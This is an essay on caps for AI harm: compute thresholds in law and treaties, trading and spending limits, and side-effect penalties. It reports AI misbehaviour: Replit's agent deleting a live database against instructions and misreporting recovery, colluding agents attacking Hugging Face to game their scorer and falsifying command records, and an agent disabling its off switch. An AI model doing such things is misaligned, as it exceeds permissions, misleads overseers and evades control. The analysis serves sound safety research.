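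The Slammer worm showed why a plant might want a one-way link. It entered the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down. If the plant's only connection to the outside had been a one-way link, the worm could not have come in over the network, even if the engineers knew nothing about the flaw it exploited.

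The limit here is zero, which is safe whatever a message contains but practical only where a machine can work without incoming data. Plants still need software updates, and staff often bring them in on portable drives. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is widely thought to have entered the plant's isolated network on such a drive.

A link that let data in but not out would have admitted the Slammer worm, which needed no reply. The same link would keep model weights in, no matter how long an intruder waited or how well they compressed the weights. RAND's strictest level can isolate stored copies that nobody is using, but copies that serve customers have to send answers out.

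## Training-compute thresholds in law

Governments can also limit the computation used to train a model, which lets them act before there are any weights to steal. Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Troynikov's forum comment proposed limiting computing power in general, and several laws and draft treaties already set thresholds for training compute.

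Training compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and an inspector can count chips without reading anything the model writes. If a developer has $n$ chips that can each perform at most $s$ operations per second, then after $t$ seconds the total can't exceed

$$C \le n\,s\,t,$$

which is the same kind of sum as the one for a battery and its power supply. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days can therefore perform at most $7.8 \times 10^{25}$, whatever software they run.

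### Lines that trigger duties

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), point to an explanatory passage in the Act that counts the computation for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as the main training run.

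California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for fine-tuning. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires any developer above the threshold to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

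None of these laws limits the size of model a developer may train. Exceeding a threshold brings duties and scrutiny. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But those powers concern how a provider behaves and what its model can do, so a high operation count alone doesn't ban a model.

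Lawmakers also don't assume that models below the threshold are safe. Article 51 lets the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and SB 53's preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. California's revenue test spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance, but a company's revenue has little to do with how much harm its model can do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports critics' concern that companies will stop just short of $10^{26}$ operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be almost as capable as one just over the threshold, whereas a circuit 10% below the ignition threshold doesn't ignite the gas.

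Operations can in principle be metered, but regulators don't yet meter them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. In November 2026, civil society groups and researchers sent an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

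### A draft treaty with an actual ban

Proposals for a real cap go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. Under the agreement, which the United States and China would lead, nobody could train a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring.

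To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would perform $10^{22}$ operations in about two weeks but need about four years to reach $10^{24}$. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring threshold at $10^{22}$ but could not easily break the ban at $10^{24}$. The inequality works well here because inspectors can enforce the limit without understanding what a model does.

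Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is a guess. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for an outright ban. Those figures range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold disagreement not found in measurements of hydrogen's ignition energy.

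The ban would also come too late for some models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Both are over their limit, and anyone can download the weights of either. The draft lets people keep using current AI because it aims to prevent much more capable systems. Scher and colleagues say the ban has to stop training early because, once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures.

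### What one answer costs

The operations in a single answer are a tiny fraction of those in training. A language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it writes. With $W$ parameters, that is $2W$ operations per token. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the calculation to find out how to adjust each parameter. If a developer trains the model on $D$ tokens and the model later writes an answer of $L$ tokens, then

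$$\frac{\text{training}}{\text{answer}} \approx \frac{6WD}{2WL} = \frac{3D}{L}.$$

The size of the model cancels out of the ratio between the operations used in training and those used to write an answer. A model with a trillion parameters reaches the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. An answer of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, takes $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, so the training took as many operations as 500 million such answers. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the operations needed to read the question, for instance, and because many training runs include long stages of trial and error. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the training still took as many operations as tens of millions of answers.

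A training cap can influence what a model can do, but it can't limit what happens after any one answer. Capping the operations in each answer wouldn't help much either, because a dangerous one-line answer takes fewer operations than a long harmless one.

### Why a fixed line moves

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, after $t$ years a cap of $C$ operations allows a model as capable as one that would take $C g^t$ operations today. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year. The table applies three rates to their cap of $10^{24}$.

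| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | Operations needed today for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3 times | 27 times | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 6 times | 216 times | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ |

At 3 times a year, the ban would soon allow models as capable as some that are now above the EU's threshold, and at 6 times a year, it would allow models as capable as some that are now above California's.

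The rate is quite uncertain. Scher and colleagues take theirs from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who estimated that the operations needed for a given performance halve about every eight months. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, so a rate of 6 times a year is high but not absurd. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but a model's dangerous abilities might improve faster or slower than its average score.

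Progress can also come in sudden jumps that don't show up in an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the number of operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator might have little warning of the next such jump.

Regulators could lower the cap every year to compensate. If training methods became 3 times as efficient each year, a cap that starts at $10^{24}$ operations would have to fall to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ after five years, and 16 H100s could perform that many in six days. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them or that it would be right to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods too. That may well be necessary for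 their plan, but it removes much of the appeal of counting operations. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and judge whether an idea leads towards superintelligence, which no instrument can measure.

The EU's threshold has nearly the opposite problem. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and found that the Commission had not committed to an update. A threshold that triggers paperwork therefore tends to be raised as ordinary models get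 bigger, whereas a cap meant to hold abilities constant would have to be lowered.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best tool for identifying potentially risky models and triggering closer scrutiny, though it isn't enough by itself. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and regulators can then spend their limited time testing the few models above the threshold. Because the threshold only selects models for testing, it can tolerate false alarms and doesn't need to mark a known amount of compute below which harm is impossible. It does need to avoid missing too many dangerous models.

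Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds will miss dangerous models. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker's paper argues that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore whatever makes a model more capable after training. Heim and Koessler could accept much of this and still want to use thresholds as a filter, because they expect regulators to use other tests too. The disagreement is mostly about how many dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and the filter probably becomes harder to defend as small models improve.

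One way to keep the filter current is to count "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Heim and Koessler consider it highly promising. But the efficiency gain can't be measured from the chips alone. Someone has to test models and decide which tests matter, so effective compute is harder to measure than plain operations.

### Reasoning at run time

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called its largest model. This is only suggestive evidence of how much the extra computation can achieve,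 because the difference is small and OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warns that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful as those above it by using more compute when it answers, which threatens the whole approach. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the same loophole and three others: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model that is already trained. Training a model on another model's answers also avoids most of the original compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that would need $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only $10^{24}$ in one that reasons longer, but offers no measurement for that comparison.

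The extra computation is small next to training. A trillion-parameter model using 10,000 times as many operations as our long answer would need $2 \times 10^{20}$, one 50,000th of the EU's threshold. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could do this in about seven hours. But Ord points out that many techniques for using extra run-time compute reach a plateau, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to make good use of most of it. Scher and colleagues concede that reasoning at run time is an early sign that their plan's assumptions may be changing, but they think an agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

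Some researchers would count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes approximating ability by a weighted sum of logarithms, which we can write as

$$\text{ability} \approx a \log(\text{training compute}) + b \log(\text{run-time compute}).$$

If $b$ were half of $a$, a model trained with a hundredth of the operations could make up the difference by using 10,000 times as much computation per answer. The formula is a sensible summary, but a regulator can't easily turn it into a threshold, because training compute is known when training ends, whereas users can choose a new amount of run-time compute for every question, and nobody monitors people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Ansari therefore reviews twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models while they run. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but Ansari rates none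 adequate against an uncooperative state that deploys a model.

### How many agents can work at once

Compute limits work better against harms that need a lot of work. An AI agent that runs on a trillion-parameter model and writes 50 tokens per second needs about $10^{14}$ operations per second. Two of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban processing speeds above $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations per second. Hardware at the lower limit could support at most 100,000 such agents, and hardware at the higher limit a million. The limit holds whatever the agents are doing, and the totals for different data centres can be added together.

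This is a real cap on plans that need a million agents, such as running most of an economy or a vast research programme. It also limits how quickly a group of AI systems could improve their successors, as long as that work takes many experiments on many chips.

The same limit does little to prevent smaller jobs. Writing the million differently worded false stories from the discussion of forwarding limits, at 200 tokens each, takes $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Sixteen H100s could do this in 14 hours at half their top speed, or in about three days at a tenth of it, which is more realistic for writing text. One agent that finds the right flaw in widely used software would need far fewer operations. Efficiency gains also weaken the cap, because the same chips can run more agents if a smaller model can do the same job.

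### Limiting electricity instead

Electricity is attractive because utilities already meter it and a large data centre is hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. H100s running at half speed would then use about 8 gigawatt-hours to perform $10^{25}$ operations. Spread over 90 days, that is 3.6 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 3,000 American homes.

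A cap on electricity would become outdated faster than a cap on operations, because chips improve as well as training methods. If chips performed 40% more operations per joule each year and training efficiency tripled each year, the same electricity would support 74 times as much effective training after three years. The developer could also split a training run among several sites or generate its own power, which the utility would not meter.

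An electricity meter can't show what the power is for, either. A data centre that trains a dangerous model can have the same bill as one that stores photographs or serves a hospital. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, has dealt with a similar problem by asking customers how they use their power. It has a separate rate for those who devote at least 50 kilowatts to mining cryptocurrency, and it can charge customers differently if it later finds that they misdescribed their use. A similar rule could help regulators find large training runs, but one long answer from our trillion-parameter model would use only about 15 watt-hours, roughly enough to charge a phone.

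## Trading limits and limits on what AI agents may do

An electricity meter can't show what the power is used for, but some limits work without that information. Stockbrokers cap the money their computers can put at risk without needing to know why the computers are trading. The American broker Knight Capital had such a limit in 2012 but had not connected it to the system that sent out its orders. On 1 August, that system sent orders for 45 minutes that led to a loss of more than $460 million.

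The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written software to take part. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned on the old code.

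The old code split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to decide when to stop and had not retested the old code, so the eighth server kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others.

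Staff could have caught the error before the market opened, when Knight's computers sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

Knight put trades that it couldn't match to a customer's order into a special account, which had a position limit of $2 million. No automatic control linked that limit to the sending of orders. Managers could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits. Assuming the account took in the whole $6.65 billion at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in about a second.

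### Limits checked before each trade

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

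A limit on the total matters because a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let through nearly all of Knight's trades, which averaged about 100 shares.

A limit on the total also works against faults that nobody has predicted. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. It responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these changes for addressing only the specific problem that had occurred. Knight could have set a firm-wide limit on positions without knowing about the test data or the old code on a server.

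Money meets the three tests for a cap, at least for the firm's own loss. A firm that has bought $2 million of shares can lose at most $2 million on them, so each dollar has a known maximum harm. Dollars spent on 154 stocks add up to one total. A computer can multiply a price by a number of shares without any information about why the order was placed. Short sales are a partial exception to the first test, because a share price can rise without limit. A firm that sells $2 million of shares short loses $4 million if the price triples.

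People still have to choose the limit and keep it in force. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists common failures. Some firms set unreasonable thresholds, or don't make sure that a temporary increase ends. Others run several controls but never consider them together. Even a firm that avoids these failures sees only the orders placed through it, so a customer with accounts at two brokers has two limits.

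The cap also does little for everyone else in the market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. A position limit would have kept Knight's trades too small to do this, but it can't stop people from moving prices in other ways. The false AP post moved prices without any trade by its author.

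### Spending limits for AI agents

Payment companies have begun building similar limits for AI agents that buy things. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user can sign a digital instruction that sets a maximum price for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, gives a merchant a payment credential with a maximum amount and an expiry date. Companies can also issue an agent its own virtual card with a spending limit.

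A spending limit works whatever makes the agent spend too much. If a firm gives an agent a card with a limit of $200 a month, it can lose no more than that through the card, whether a malicious web page tricks the agent or the agent misreads a price. If the firm runs 1,200 agents, each with its own card, it can lose at most $240,000 a month, and it can set a lower limit on the shared account behind the cards.

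A spending limit covers only the money an agent spends. An agent that pays a few dollars for a fraudulent site's web address, for example, can do harm far greater than the price. Many of the most damaging things an agent can do with a computer cost nothing.

### A single command

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building. He had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, but he later found that he could. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating the databases agents use during development from live ones.

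A daily limit of 1,000 commands would not have prevented this, and neither would a limit of one. The deletion took a single command, but thousands of ordinary commands might do nothing worse than rearrange some text. If $N$ is the number of actions an agent may take and $h_{max}$ is the most harm that any one of them can do, then

$$\text{total harm} \le N \times h_{max}.$$

A stockbroker can set $h_{max}$ by limiting the size of each order. A thousand purchases of at most $10,000 each put at most $10 million at risk. For an agent that runs commands on a computer, $h_{max}$ is the value of everything its account has permission to destroy, so removing its permission to delete reduces the possible harm far more than halving $N$ does.

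Limiting the number of actions works for harms that need many of them, such as guessing passwords or sending spam. The throttle on computer worms is one such limit.

### Budgets that agents can pool

The bound above also assumes that harms add up, so ten agents can do at most ten times the harm of one. An incident in July 2026 shows how this can fail. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, and agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

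Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, and mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR thinks together they reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from such an experiment, since its run would be over.

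Each agent had a limited budget for its task, but these budgets did not limit the project as a whole. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Other agents acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little budget left, because little would be lost by sacrificing their remaining effort. Limits on separate agents therefore fail in the same way as the cap on bits, which does not work against people who pool their answers.

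The evidence has some weaknesses. METR had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the very long transcripts, and says it is hard to tell how much cooperating helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. But the attack did happen, and the agents discovered its main steps separately and shared them.

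OpenAI could have added up these agents' budgets, because it was running all of them. A cap on the total for all 1,200 would limit their combined computation, but it would still be a poor guide to the harm, for the same reason that a limit on one agent's commands is. Isolating the agents would work better, but here the agents still left messages in a shared store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

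The incident also raises a problem for the metering test, because a count of commands is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Some agents worked out how to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small tests, though it could not rule out more extensive ones that it had missed. The market access rule similarly requires American brokers to keep trading limits under their direct and exclusive control, with some exceptions for customers that are themselves brokers.

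### Trying to measure impact

If counting actions doesn't work, one could try to measure how much each action changes the world. AI researchers have studied this as the problem of side effects. For example, an agent told to carry a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase on the way, ideally without being told to.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it closes off possibilities. Let $s$ be the current state of the agent's surroundings, and let $s'$ be the state they would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let $R(s;x)$ be how easily the agent can get from $s$ to some other state $x$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

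$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose an agent looks after three files that it can delete but not recreate. Each file is either present or gone, so there are $2^3 = 8$ states, all of which stay reachable if the agent does nothing. After it deletes one file, it can reach only the 4 states without that file, so the penalty, which is the share of states lost, is 4/8. If the agent could restore the file from a backup, the penalty would be zero.

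The table compares this with two other measures. Unreachability, an older idea, covers only whether the agent can return to where it would have been. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals has changed. Here each goal is to open one of the three files.

| Files deleted | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Unreachability | Attainable utility |
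|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

The unreachability penalty is the same for losing one file as for losing all three, so an agent that has deleted one has no reason to spare the others. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but slowly in this example. With 100 files, deleting the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, and deleting the other 99 adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. The attainable utility penalty grows in proportion to the number of files deleted, but only because the goals in the example treat the files equally and separately.

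The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus $\beta$ times the penalty, where the designer chooses $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10, deleting one file lowers the agent's total reward by 5 points. The agent would not delete a file to save time worth one point, but it would if the task were worth 50 points and required the deletion. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility because some tasks require side effects, as when an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs.

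### How the penalties did in tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal and could either trap the box in a corner or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. The agent learned the longer route with relative reachability or attainable utility, but it trapped the box with unreachability, because moving the box at all already incurred the maximum penalty.

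The choice of comparison state caused stranger behaviour. When the penalty compared the current state with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the penalty compared the current state with a world where the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then, under some versions of the penalty, put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step fixed both problems. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent driving there would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

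These results show that the penalties can work, but not that a designer would know how to set them. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each room and kept the best. They judged performance with a score the agent couldn't see, which measured what the designer really wanted, including whether the vase survived. A designer who faces unlisted hazards has no such score. The exact form of relative reachability also requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld.

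Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents in simple environments surprisingly avoided side effects even when the other goals were random, so nobody had to specify what counted as a side effect. This is as close as the research comes to a measure of impact that doesn't depend on the type of hazard.

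Turner's method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a room where an agent could disable its own off switch. When they measured change against a world where the agent had never acted, penalties for losses alone let it disable the switch, but penalties for any change did not. However, an agent penalised for every change may also avoid changes that people want.

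Neither measure distinguishes valuable files from worthless ones, so in the example, deleting a customer database incurs the same penalty as deleting a blank page. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. That would probably improve the agent's behaviour, but the penalty would then depend on people's judgments about what matters, so it would fail the metering test.

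Penalising an AI agent for making states unreachable is harder with messages, because reading one cannot be undone. A harmless reply and a dangerous one both make some states unreachable, so to penalise the dangerous one more heavily, the agent would need a model that predicts what the reader will do next.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a statistical method that adjusts $\beta$, the weight on the penalty, while the agent works. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is an improvement on guessing $\beta$. However, someone must still decide which outcomes are undesirable, and limiting their rate does little good if the first one destroys something irreplaceable. An agent that causes one bad outcome in 10,000 actions might meet its target even if that outcome is deleting the database.

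### Multiplying rate, impact and reach

Two authors from outside mainstream AI safety research have proposed a quantity that sounds much like energy. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define the "decision-energy density" of a person or an AI system as

$$E = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho,$$

where $\lambda$ is how many decisions it makes per unit of time, $\iota$ is their average impact, and $\rho$ is their reach, the number of places where each decision takes effect. Adding up $E$ over all the people and systems involved gives a total.

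The formula reasonably describes why AI systems might do more harm than a person making similar mistakes. An AI can make more decisions an hour, and a company can apply each one in more places. An operator can also measure two of the three factors by counting decisions and the machines they affect, as the worm throttle and CrowdStrike's staged releases do.

But nobody can compute the product $E$ without already knowing the impact. CrowdStrike's faulty file went to the usual machines at the usual rate, and only its impact was different. Capping $E$ beforehand would have required knowing that the file was faulty. Averaging also hides the problem, since a million harmless commands and one disastrous deletion can have a modest average impact.

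Shu and Wei concede that decision-energy is not a conserved physical quantity. They compare it to market power in economics, which is useful though not physical, and leave calibration to later work. The comparison is fair, but a regulator who wants to cap market power also has to argue about what market power is in each case.

A simpler part of their paper explains why a low error rate may not be enough. If each of $N$ independent actions has a probability $p$ of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such event is

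$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If the chance $p$ that a single action causes a loss is one in a million, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss. With 1,200 such agents, the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 70%. A limit on the number of actions would therefore be useful if someone knew the largest possible value of $p$, which depends on what the agents have permission to do.

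### Asking permission for what can't be undone

Shu and Wei draw a more practical conclusion that doesn't depend on their formula. They argue that AI systems should have no authority over decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as using force, shutting down critical infrastructure, selling off large financial holdings or releasing software that copies itself. AI systems also should not directly control critical resources such as weapons or bank accounts, or be able to expand their own permissions faster than a low rate without outside approval.

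Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions deals with the Replit case much better than limiting the number of commands. A person would have to approve the deletion, but the agent could make any number of harmless edits. The limit on unapproved irreversible actions is zero, so nobody has to work out how many would be safe.

Shu and Wei also offer a theorem that such rules keep humans in control, but it is weaker than it sounds. According to the theorem, an AI's authority to expand itself has a fixed ceiling, yet one of the theorem's conditions lets that authority grow at a rate of up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the authority can grow by $\varepsilon t$ after a time $t$, which eventually exceeds any ceiling. Most of the rest follows from assuming that humans keep the decisive powers. The advice may still be good, because a second person can catch a mistake.

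The main difficulty is deciding which actions are irreversible. The same delete command is harmless if there is a recent backup and disastrous if there isn't. In Lemkin's case the agent misjudged this, though in the safer direction. An agent that wrongly believed a backup existed would not have asked for permission unless the computer required it for every deletion. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. In the Hugging Face incident, permission to install software was enough to let agents send each other messages, and a list of irreversible actions would hardly have included installing software.

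Approval also takes time. If 1,200 agents each ask for approval once an hour and each request takes a minute to read, 20 people must read without a break. They will be tempted to approve everything. Shu and Wei warn that a person who only approves a machine's proposals under time pressure no longer controls the outcome, and they expect competition to weaken such rules in small steps that each seem sensible. A company might first let the AI carry out low-risk actions, then handle exceptions, then manage its own access.

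Making actions reversible takes fewer people than judging each command. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, and the agent has no permission to shorten that period, the database's owner can undo a deletion whatever caused it. The company pays for some extra storage. A bank can delay large transfers for a day, and engineers can let agents work on a copy of a system before changing the real one. These measures come closest to the physical limits on machines, because they reduce the worst damage one command can do. They work only for losses that someone notices in time, and only where a copy or a delay is practical.

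Sending information is irreversible, however, even with backups. An agent can apologise for an email or delete a post, but it can't make the reader forget. A strict approval rule would therefore cover every message an AI sends outside the company that runs it. A firm could review a few public announcements a day, but for an AI service that answers a billion questions, people would have to read every answer and judge what each reader might do with it.
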